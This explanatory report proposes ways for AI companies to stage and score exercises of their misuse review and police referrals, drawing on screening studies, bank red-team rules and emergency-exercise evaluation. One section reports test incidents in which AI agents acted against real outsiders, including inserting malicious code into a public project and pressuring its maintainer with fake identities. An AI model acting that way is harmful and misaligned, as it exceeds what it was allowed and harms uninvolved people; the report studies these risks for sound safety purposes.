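The table compares four settings for running an exercise. The entries are based on how each setting works, not on trials at AI companies.

| Setting | What it adds | What stays unreal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | People's knowledge of the rules and of who decides | Every action, and the search for the threat | Very little, apart from upsetting material |
| Replica of the service | Working software and timed decisions | The company's real accounts and traffic | A message or call that leaves the replica |
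| Recorded cases in the real review queue | Reviewers at their normal work, with no warning | Detection, the chatbot's replies and the user's reaction to a ban | Delays to real cases, or a real police report about an invented man |
| Test accounts on the live service | Live detection, account linking, bans and appeals | Only the person behind the account | All of these, plus action against real users whom the software links to the test account |

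An exercise on the live service can harm real users in ways that are easy to overlook. If a controller runs the staged account from home, software that looks for banned people could link it to a relative's account and close both.

A company can divide one scenario between these settings. To test the second account, controllers could ban a live test account themselves, open another, and see whether anyone connects the two. The new account wouldn't need to contain any threats. The threats from day 4 could go into the review queue as a recorded case, while the emergency on day 9 stays on the replica. The scenario would no longer be continuous, but the company would take the greatest risk only for the parts it can't test on a copy.

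### Why advance notice changes behaviour

Doctors have measured how much people's performance changes when they know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening queue over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a staged case, and together they missed 30% of the staged cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

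The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study, and 50% of cases had cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher share of cancers, since they would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Their design can't separate the effects of the two changes. An announced exercise has the same problem, because reviewers learn from the announcement both that someone is watching and that a threat is probably coming.

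People may make different decisions when they are observed, even if threats stay rare. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know they are being observed change how readily they report a target, to avoid mistakes. Video recording improved detection overall, but rare targets were still harder to detect, according to a summary in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

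Telling staff about an exercise in advance can also endanger real people. A reviewer who expects a staged case involving a killer over a weekend may mistake a real case for the exercise and leave it until Monday. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat every case as real until an authorised person tells them otherwise.

An announced exercise is still better for training staff or finding out whether they can do a task at all. To find out what they do on an ordinary night, the company could copy the hospital's arrangement. Reviewers would agree in advance that staged cases may appear over the next several months, but they wouldn't be told when or how many.

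### Staged threats at airports

Airports use staged threats in real security queues every day. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, she checks the bag's image again without the added picture. TIP systems usually add threats to between 1% and 4% of bag images. Screeners know the system is monitoring them, but they don't know which image will contain the next staged threat.

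Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these staged threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught with TIP, so the TIP results overstated how well they detected real items.

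Some of this difference may come from unconvincing images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a third looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, while others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags. A staged threat from a chatbot account with no history might look just as out of place.

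Buser and colleagues warn against replacing covert tests with TIP, partly because TIP tests only how people read X-ray images. A covert test can also show whether staff search a bag or a person properly. IFSEC Global reported that undercover officers in the United States got mock weapons past checkpoints more than 70% of the time, down from 95% in a similar investigation two years earlier. Failure rates this high show why an organisation might accept the trouble of a live test. They don't show that American screeners are worse than European ones, because the American officers may have used harder items or better disguises than the European testers.

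### When threats are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-search task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Searchers may give up sooner or want stronger evidence before they report anything.

Misuse reviewers could easily face odds like these. In the earlier example of a monitor that wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations, fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations were harmful.

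*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) provides the closest evidence about text. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" to mean that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. The result may not carry over fully to misuse reviewers, because they look for danger all day, while a clerk has other work to do.

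Staged cases can reduce these misses, but they also change how people judge real cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people labelled blood cells on a medical app. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells too, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

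For an AI company, a false alarm can put a harmless person under suspicion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flagged conversations are real threats, and a burst of staged cases moves reviewers from the hospital clinic's error rates to the laboratory's. The reviewers would catch about two more threats and escalate about 69 more harmless users. Those rates come from mammograms, so this example only illustrates the trade-off.

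The choice of staged threats also matters. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 staged targets with feedback to 250 ordinary trials helped the students find the real targets, and false alarms stayed very low. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind was staged. A company that always stages threats from angry former employees may get better at finding those threats but few others.

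Staged cases may not be the best remedy, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that staged cases improved detection no more than having two people read each case. But adding reviewers can also fail to help. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. Majority votes of seven students did slightly worse than the average student.

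None of these experiments involved reviewers of chatbot conversations. Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, but the size of the effect could be quite different. A reviewer may spend several minutes on a case, read older chats and ask a colleague, while most of these studies tested one person's judgement of one image.

An AI company would also struggle to copy the scale of TIP. Airports can add the same gun image to scans of thousands of different bags, but a reviewer may remember a distinctive conversation and recognize it when it is reused. If 20 reviewers each handled 80 cases a day and 2.9% were staged, as at the airport in the study, the company would need about 46 staged cases every working day.

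With fewer cases, the company shouldn't use the results to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues needed an average of 125 staged images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the same formula, ten images would give a reliability of only about 0.16. Ten staged conversations could still reveal a problem shared by a whole shift, such as nobody working at night being able to see a user's earlier chats.

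### How European banks test live systems

European banks let hired testers attack the systems that serve their customers. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the method, called threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming, and divides it into three phases.

During preparation, the bank forms a small control team, agrees on the scope and finds outside specialists. In the testing phase, a threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. This information shapes the scenarios. External red-team testers then try to compromise the bank's critical functions as a real attacker would. According to the ECB, the bank's defenders, called the blue team, don't know about the test in advance.

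The control team knows about the test and manages its risks, which include a system crash and the loss or disclosure of data. According to guidance from ECB (2025), the team has to keep the bank's management body informed and make sure any effect on the business stays within the level of risk the bank has accepted.

In the closure phase, the testers and defenders write reports and go through the attack together in a review called purple teaming. The defenders can explain what they saw at each step, and the testers can show them what they missed. The EU's technical rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing, so these tests are far longer than most emergency exercises.

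TIBER-EU provides the procedure for threat-led tests that EU law now requires of banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires these tests of significant banks at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow adds that the obligation covers banks identified for such testing and that the ECB is the responsible authority for significant banks. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in February 2025 to match DORA's technical standards, according to its *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). In June, the European Union (2025) published those standards in a regulation that follows TIBER-EU's method and structure. The ECB adopted the framework for these tests in November.

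An AI company could copy most of this arrangement. A few people, but not the reviewers, would know about the exercise, and outside testers could play the user in a scenario that draws on recent misuse. A bank's defenders can often respond by blocking an intruder, but misuse reviewers may report a person to the police, so the control team would need someone who sees every outgoing report in time to stop it.

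### When tests reach outsiders

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what can happen when testers misjudge the boundary of a test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

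This behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

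A staged user in a misuse exercise has a much simpler job than these agents. A language model playing the user only needs to send messages to the chatbot, so controllers can deny it internet access and other tools. They should check before the exercise that this access is blocked, and monitor the messages as the model sends them. Telling the model to leave outsiders alone is not an adequate substitute for these controls.

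### Safety rules for an AI exercise

The following rules are proposals for AI companies that draw on these examples.

A safety controller should be able to stop the exercise without asking the manager who commissioned it. Good reasons to stop include a real emergency, an attempt to contact an outsider, or a player in distress. In an announced exercise, everyone should know the stop signal, perhaps the phrase "real event, stop the exercise". After a stop, someone may have to reverse the staged bans and tell anyone who received a false report that it was part of the exercise.

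In an unannounced exercise, players can't know the signal, so the safety controller should be on call day and night with a list of the staged accounts. Only the manager about to contact someone outside the company should be able to ask the controller whether a case is staged, because if every reviewer could ask, they would soon learn to check anything unusual.

Marking records creates a similar difficulty. WHO's label "EXERCISE ONLY" would tell reviewers that a case is staged, so the mark should be invisible to them but readable by the software that sends reports and counts bans. The mark would also help staff keep staged cases out of published statistics and the data that trains classifiers. Evans and colleagues took a comparable approach. They gave staged patients fictitious names and numbers, kept them out of the official results, and told radiologists the truth only if they tried to enter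 a final abnormal report.

A misuse exercise can end the surprise at the same moment, when the manager decides to make a referral. A manager who still believes the threat is real will call the real police, and a simulation cell can't intercept a call to a number it doesn't control. The safety controller should therefore step in before the call, explain that the case is staged, and ask the manager to continue with the simulated police. This makes the call less realistic, but the company has already seen whether staff would decide to make it.

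An exercise can harm real users through its mistakes, and also by exposing their private conversations to its staff. Writers should invent the conversations used in the exercise, because changing the names in a real one may not hide who wrote it. An evaluator who sits beside a reviewer will also see other people's private chats, so evaluators from outside the company should receive only the logs of the staged cases.

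Reviewers already read disturbing material. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists licensed counsellors, group therapy and screening of job applicants as protections for reviewers. Staged threats add to their burden, so they should be free to decline. A controller should tell them the threat was staged as soon as their part is over, so that nobody goes home on day 9 believing that a man will attack his former manager the next morning.

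Finally, the company has to keep enough capacity for real cases. The two reviewers in the surge example can together handle 20 cases an hour. If 18 real cases arrive in an hour, they have time for only two staged ones. The surge of 200 chats should therefore run on the replica, with reviewers who are not covering the live queue. Controllers could also withdraw staged cases whenever a real one has waited longer than an agreed limit.

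The extra work may continue after the exercise. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing emails at a government ministry, warns that simulated phishing campaigns can burden security staff if employees start reporting legitimate emails. The ministry's security department did not report a problem at the time, but the researchers had no data on false alarms. An AI company could keep extra reviewers on duty for a few weeks and count how many escalated cases specialists dismiss. If that number rose sharply, the company should postpone the next exercise.

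## How is performance scored from first signal to final action?

In an HSEEP exercise, capability targets define good performance. Each target is a performance threshold with three parts, which FEMA calls the critical task (what people must do), the impact (on what scale) and the timeframe (how quickly). In FEMA's example for hazardous spills, a city must assess, contain and begin cleaning up releases at a given number of sites within a given time, and the city fills in both numbers.

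### Writing a target that staff can miss

Official example targets aren't always easy to score. *Appendix B* (2022), the reference material for a course on HSEEP, includes a target that the fictional Liberty County equip shelters for "an unknown number of affected residents within 24-72 hours". If staff opened one shelter with 50 beds after 60 hours, an evaluator couldn't tell whether they had met the target.

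For day 9 of the invented nine-day scenario, a company could write this target:

> Within 135 minutes of receiving a threat that names a victim, a place and a time, recognise the danger and give the responsible police force the facts that company rules allow, for one such case on a normal weekend evening.

The target's scale is one case because the scenario tests only one. A company that wants to handle three at once should write that into the target and stage three cases in the exercise. The clock starts when the company receives the threat. If it started when someone flagged the threat, a support desk could leave a report unread for an hour without hurting the score. The clock stops when the police have the facts, so leaving a voicemail doesn't count.

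A real company would set the time limit by working back from how long the police need. The man in the scenario plans to act at eight the next morning, so a call after 135 minutes would leave the police more than 11 hours. The same limit would be too long for a threat to act within the hour, so the company might need a separate limit for such threats.

It also needs a target for harmless users, such as "over the nine days, refer neither of the two lookalike users to the police". Otherwise staff could score well by calling the police about everyone.

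Under each target, planners list critical tasks, the specific actions needed to meet it. Here they would include reading the man's earlier chats and finding the right police force. The exercise evaluation guide is a form that lists the targets and tasks, with space for notes and a rating.

### The four ratings

HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) and *Appendix B* define the four ratings in the same words. The US Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) still uses the same labels.

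| Rating | Did staff achieve the objective? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added safety risk, and staff followed plans, policies and laws |
| S: performed with some challenges | Yes | As for P, but evaluators saw ways to work better or faster |
| M: performed with major challenges | Yes | Staff harmed other activities, added to safety risks or broke a plan, policy or law |
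| U: unable to be performed | No | None |

HSEEP's form has one rating per target, while TRB's has one per critical task. Rating each task is more useful for a chain of handoffs, because a single rating for the whole chain doesn't show which step went wrong. Both forms end with a rating for the whole capability. FEMA tells evaluators to consider all the targets when they choose that overall rating, but gives no formula.

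Evaluators have not always given ratings while observing. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007), the evaluation volume of the older manual, described the guide as "neither a grading tool nor a scorecard". Evaluators marked each task as fully, partially or not completed, and wrote their analysis afterwards. Letter ratings are useful to managers, but the notes and times contain most of what a company needs to fix problems.

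### Scoring day 9

Suppose staff close the man's second account on day 6, as they should. The threat then reaches the company at 18:10 on day 9, in a photograph that his sister sends to the support desk. Evaluators record the following times.

| Stage | Ends when | Clock time | Target (minutes) | Actual (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The support desk flags the photograph | 18:22 | 15 | 12 |
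| Queueing | A reviewer opens the case | 19:57 | 60 | 95 |
| Review | The reviewer escalates it | 20:17 | 30 | 20 |
| Referral | The simulated police desk has the facts | 20:57 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | | | 135 | 167 |

The response took 32 minutes too long. Queueing ran over by 35 minutes and referral by 10, while the support desk and the reviewer finished a combined 13 minutes early. A manager who saw only the total might tell reviewers to read faster, even though the review step finished with the most time to spare.

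The day before, a reviewer had also mistaken the novelist's case for a real threat when the villain chose a place and a day for his attack, and the company referred the novelist to the simulated police. It did not refer the student, the other lookalike user. The company therefore referred one of its two lookalike users, and one of its two referrals was wrong.

HSEEP's definitions leave the rating for the first target open. On a strict reading, staff deserve a U because they missed the time limit and so did not meet the target. But the objective was to get urgent information to the police, who had it 11 hours before the planned attack. An M seems fairer, because a U would treat a call after 167 minutes the same as no call at all. The second target more clearly gets a U, because staff had to leave both harmless users alone and did not.

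Planners should decide before the exercise how a missed time limit affects the rating, or evaluators may choose whichever interpretation suits the company. Planners should also report the response time alongside the letter rating. If the next exercise took 140 minutes, the response would be much faster but might still be rated M.

### Finding the fault in the records

Evaluators need records to find out why queueing took 95 minutes. DHS advises them to collect duty logs and the records of automated systems straight after the exercise, and compares this to preserving evidence after a real incident.

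According to the log in the example, two reviewers closed 31 older cases between 18:22 and 19:57, at their usual pace of six minutes per case. The software gives its own flags a priority score, but it adds reports from the support desk to the end of the queue. If it had put the photograph at the front, a reviewer would have opened it within about six minutes, and the whole response would have taken at most 78 minutes, within the company's target even with the slow referral.

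The referral stage has a different fault. A specialist opens the case at 20:21 and approves the referral at 20:36. The duty manager receives it at 20:38, and the police desk has the facts 19 minutes later. The log doesn't show what the manager did during those 19 minutes, so an evaluator has to ask. DHS tells evaluators to wait for a break in activity before asking, and to avoid prompting the player. The manager explains that it took a quarter of an hour to find the right phone number for Westmere.

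Timestamps can also be misleading. If the support desk's clock were five minutes ahead of the review queue's, the true detection time could be 7 minutes or 17, depending on which system recorded which event. A time of 17 minutes would miss the target. A log may also show when a reviewer opened a case, but not that she then spent ten minutes on another one. Evaluators should synchronise the clocks before the exercise and check the important times against a second record.

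Medical simulations suggest that observers agree more easily on when something happened than on whether it did. In *Validation of a Novel Mobile Application for Assessing Pediatric Tracheostomy Emergency Simulations*, doctors and medical students used an app to record the steps of an emergency procedure. Their timestamps agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. Their agreement on whether a step had occurred was lower, at 0.81 on a different scale. The first score was probably helped by the fact that raters can compare times only for steps they both recorded. In a misuse exercise, raters could easily time when a reviewer opened the case, but they might disagree about whether the reviewer considered the earlier chats.

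### Breaking a good rule or following a bad one

The reviewers who took the older cases first did nothing wrong, because company policy required them to work in order. The reviewer who misjudged the novelist broke the rule requiring reviewers to read the earlier chapters before escalating. Evaluators can distinguish a problem with the policy from a reviewer's mistake by asking first whether staff followed the policy, and then whether the action suited the case.

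| | The action suited the case | The action did not suit the case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed policy | The specialist approved the referral of the man | Reviewers left his case behind 31 others |
| Staff broke policy | A support agent phones a reviewer instead of using the form (this did not happen) | A reviewer escalated the novelist's case without reading the earlier chapters |

HSEEP's ratings partly combine these two questions because P and S both require staff to follow the rules. If the support agent had saved an hour by phoning a reviewer, an evaluator who applied the definitions literally could have given a rating no higher than M. Evaluators using the older DHS manual were supposed to note both "deviations from plans or procedures" and players' creative problem-solving, though the same act can sometimes be both.

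Performance is harder to score when staff faithfully follow a bad policy. OpenAI's June 2025 decision on the Tumbler Ridge shooter might earn a P if restaged as an exercise, because staff apparently followed their criteria. The definition of a P excludes performance that adds to public safety risks, but evaluators could disagree about whether leaving a risk alone adds to it. FEMA's questions for evaluators are more helpful because they cover both what should have happened under current plans and whether those plans support the work.

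To answer the second question without hindsight, evaluators need a standard that doesn't come from the company's rules or from the ground truth. The threat assessors who checked the scenario beforehand can supply one.

Evaluators also need to find out why a breach happened before anyone blames the reviewer. If she skipped the earlier chapters because they took ten minutes to open, retraining her would achieve very little.

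### Measuring agreement

Many of these scores depend on judgement, so a company needs to know whether another person would have judged the same way. This applies to reviewers who decide cases and to evaluators who rate the reviewers. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree, but when nearly all cases are harmless, this percentage can be high even if the two people rarely agree on which cases are harmful.

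Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 flagged conversations and each escalate five. They both escalate one and both dismiss 91, so they agree on 92% of the cases. But they agree on only one of the nine conversations that at least one of them escalates.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each escalated 5% of cases at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of cases. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. *Validation of a Drug-Related Problem Classification System* gives the usual labels, under which 0.00–0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". That study used Fleiss's kappa, a version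 for three or more raters, and set 0.60 as the lowest acceptable value.

Real data can produce an even wider gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.027. Nearly every answer was the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. The sample had too little variety to show whether the raters could tell the cases apart, so the low kappa doesn't prove they were careless. A company should therefore test its reviewers on a set with plenty of threats and difficult lookalikes, though reviewers may behave differently when threats are rare.

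Times and numerical scores require a different measure, the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases and how much comes from differences between raters. The 0.99 for timestamps in the tracheostomy study was an intraclass correlation.

The reviewers can agree often and still be wrong, since they may all be following the same poor rule. The company should compare their decisions with the assessors' answers as well as with each other.

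### How consistently do evaluators rate exercises?

Research on exercise evaluators, mostly from hospitals, has produced mixed results. AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, commissioned Johns Hopkins University to develop a standard form for hospital disaster drills, partly so that hospitals could compare drills. That comparison is fair only if different observers would fill in the form similarly.

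Kaji and Lewis tested the form at a regional drill in Los Angeles in 2005, according to *Studies evaluate hospital disaster drill tools*. The form's 200 scored items were consistent with each other, which suggests that they measured something in common. But pairs of observers often gave very different ratings, perhaps because the observers lacked training or experience of disasters, or because some items were ambiguous. A form can therefore look reliable when researchers compare its items, yet give a hospital different results depending on who fills it in.

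*Inter-Agency Communication and Operations Capabilities during a Hospital Functional Exercise* (2010) reports moderate to good agreement between participants' scores for their own performance and outside evaluators' scores in a 2008 exercise with nine Massachusetts hospitals. This is encouraging for companies that can't afford many evaluators, but staff who had just mishandled a case might score themselves less frankly if their employer planned to publish the result.

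Ratings of leadership in emergency medical teams vary even more. *Exploring tools used in the assessment of Trauma Team Leadership*, a systematic review, found kappas from 0.4 to above 0.8 in the eight studies that used Cohen's version. In another study, three raters had an overall Fleiss's kappa of 0.02, almost no agreement beyond chance. The review also reports a score of 0.97, but on a measure that adjusts for lopsided answers. For two raters with two possible answers, this measure is double the observed agreement, minus one. The two reviewers in the earlier example would score 0.84 on it, but their kappa is 0.16. A company that publishes an agreement score should name the measure and give the full table of answers, because it could otherwise pick whichever number looks best.

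Specific tasks and clear instructions probably help raters agree. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, an Australian simulation trial, reports kappas of 0.56 to 0.67 between pairs of raters and raw agreement of 83% to 97%.

An AI company could have two evaluators rate every important decision separately, from the same log, before they discuss it. If one gave the day 9 response an M and the other a U, the report should include both ratings and explain the disagreement. One exercise contains too few decisions to calculate a useful kappa, so the company could have its evaluators practise on about 50 recorded cases beforehand.

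### What ten clean runs prove

Even if every evaluator agreed, one exercise would still be a single attempt. Ten successful repetitions of the referral step wouldn't show that it is very reliable either, because staff who fail one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.8¹⁰).

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an upper limit on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is the rate p for which

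(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If ten trials produce no failures, the upper limit p on the true failure rate is about 26%, because a higher rate would produce ten clean runs less than 5% of the time. For 60 trials with no failures, the limit falls to about 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates these limits, giving 30% and 5%. One failure in the 60 trials would raise the limit to about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and comparable. Ten drills with the same manager in the same week are neither independent nor a fair sample of all managers and shifts. If the company changes its referral software after the fifth drill, it may have two sets of five drills instead of one set of ten, and five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

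The same limit applies to testing for false alarms. To show at 95% confidence that staff wrongly refer fewer than 1% of lookalike users, a company would need to test about 300 lookalikes with no mistakes, and the nine-day scenario has only two. Because writers make lookalikes difficult on purpose, the error rate on them would also be higher than the rate among all harmless users.

Exercises are better at finding problems than at proving that there are none. A single wrong number proves that a contact list has a fault, however few numbers were tested.

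### Many drills, a few full exercises

A company could run 60 drills in which a duty manager has to find and reach the right police force. At 20 minutes each, they would take 20 hours. Running the nine-day exercise 60 times would take 540 days, which is too long for any company. The company should vary the managers, towns and shifts, because otherwise the drills will mainly measure how well one manager knows a particular police force's phone number.

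Drills estimate how often a step fails, but they start with that step already set up. A drill that began with the sister's photograph on a reviewer's screen would not have revealed that support reports go to the end of the queue. The full exercise did, because the case had to pass between teams. It also showed that the company should drill the search for police numbers, a step managers might have assumed was trivial.

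The company may not need staged cases to measure queueing, because its software already records how long thousands of real cases wait. If the median wait on Saturday evenings is 90 minutes, the result on day 9 was normal, and the company has a staffing or sorting problem every weekend. If the median is 20 minutes, evaluators should find out what was unusual about that evening. Staff can calculate the median from timestamps without opening anyone's conversations.

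A company could run drills every month and one or two full exercises a year. After each full exercise, it would choose new drills based on what went wrong, and the next full exercise would test whether the improved steps work together.

### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates could object that an exercise program will push companies to report more people. Managers like good scores, and an exercise that mainly rewards catching a staged attacker gives staff a reason to escalate whenever they are unsure, which reduces users' privacy. As OpenAI acknowledges, people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and most of them are no danger to anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" to weaken privacy protections before.

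A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. Rijo describes one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence that its referrals help. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in detention, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected the child, but if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the investigators had an incomplete record. An exercise can test for this by making "send both sides of the conversation, where the rules allow it" a critical task.

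Scoring false alarms as well as correct detections answers much of the objection. In the scored exercise, staff received a U for wrongly referring the novelist, and a fast call about the man could not offset it. Staff who referred everyone would always fail the second target.

But someone still has to decide how many false alarms a catch is worth. Suppose one team catches nine of ten staged threats and wrongly refers 12 harmless users to police, while another catches seven and wrongly refers two. If a company combines these results into one score, the first team wins whenever a wrongful referral subtracts less than a fifth of what a catch adds. The company would then be accepting up to five wrongful police reports for one more catch, without anyone having to say so. Reporting the two results separately at least keeps that choice visible.

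Counting wrongful referrals also misses a milder intrusion, in which a reviewer can read weeks of someone's private chats and then correctly dismiss the case. The user never finds out, and evaluators record a success. They should also count how many harmless conversations reviewers opened and how much of each user's history they read. This won't satisfy someone who thinks companies shouldn't scan private conversations for threats at all, because an exercise can test how well a company runs such a system but can't settle whether the company should have one.

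### What 200 referrals cannot show

OpenAI said its more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny adds that outsiders cannot check the number.

The same total could come from very different systems. In this invented comparison, both companies make 200 referrals in a quarter.

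| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats among its users | 220 | 1,000 |
| Real threats referred | 190 | 40 |
| Harmless users referred | 10 | 160 |
| Real threats missed | 30 | 960 |
| Share of referrals that were right | 95% | 20% |
| Share of threats referred | 86% | 4% |

A rise in the number would be just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI made 300 referrals the next quarter, its software might have improved, its criteria might have loosened, or more people might have made threats. A referral that reached the police in time also counts the same in the total as one that arrived a day late.

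Readers need to know what share of referrals were wrong, which requires following up with the police. Dividing false alarms by the number of users doesn't help much. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when Platformer reported on OpenAI's mental health research, so even if all 200 referrals had been wrong, the company could truthfully publish a false alarm rate of about one in four million users.

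The figure is also easy to confuse with other official-looking counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The child-safety reports cover a different kind of harm, and the emergency requests go in the opposite direction, from governments to the company.

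OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in its Community Safety Report, but Rijo notes that it has not said which measures the report will include. Along with the number of cases turned down, the report could usefully include how long referrals took and how many of them the police found baseless.

A company still can't count the threats it never noticed. Some come to light after an attack, and others never do. In a staged test, the organisers know about every threat, so they can count the misses. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents in this way. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. If each account had an independent 50% chance of triggering an alert, 12 accounts in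 a row would trigger none only about once in 4,000 attempts.

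## Who should choose the scenario, judge the result and publish it?

In the day 9 example, the company wrote the scenario, set the 135-minute limit, picked the evaluators and kept the logs. It could also decide whether anyone outside the company read the result. A company can learn a lot from such an exercise. But a minister or a victim's family would have little reason to trust the rating, because the company could have influenced it at every step, even without meaning to.

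### Five powers

An exercise's independence depends on who can choose the scenario, access people and records, score the response, publish the findings and require fixes.

Suppose an outside evaluator is allowed to score day 9 but has none of the other powers. The company could make the test easier by choosing a blunter threat and staging it on a quiet Tuesday morning. If it withheld the queue log, the evaluator would know that the police were told too late, but not that the software had put the sister's photograph behind 31 older cases. The company could then keep the report private and leave the queue unchanged.

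A company could follow FEMA's HSEEP manual faithfully without involving any outsiders. Under HSEEP, the lead evaluator belongs to the planning team, which makes sense because someone has to decide what to measure before the scenario is final. But that person then judges an exercise he or she helped design, and may be slow to see that the scenario was too easy. Evaluators should also know the field they observe, but a company could meet that condition using only its own staff.

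### Emergency exercises around nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants have long been subject to stricter rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the federal government began requiring regular emergency exercises around every commercial plant. The plant's operator, the state and the surrounding counties normally respond to a simulated accident every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, evaluates the operator. FEMA evaluates the state and local governments, which have to warn residents, decide whom to evacuate and measure radiation outside the plant.

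The operators pay FEMA a fee for this work, so the industry bears the cost but can't choose a friendlier evaluator.

If a serious failure in an exercise makes FEMA doubt that a state or county could protect the public, FEMA tells the NRC, and the people responsible must correct the fault quickly and may have to repeat part of the exercise. Under the NRC's longstanding rule, if the commission finds that preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance of safety and the faults remain after four months, it decides whether to shut down the reactor. An operator could therefore have its reactor shut down because of a county's mistake, which seems unfair but gives the operator a strong reason to help the county with training and equipment. A rule that marked an AI company down whenever the police misunderstood its referral would work in much the same way.

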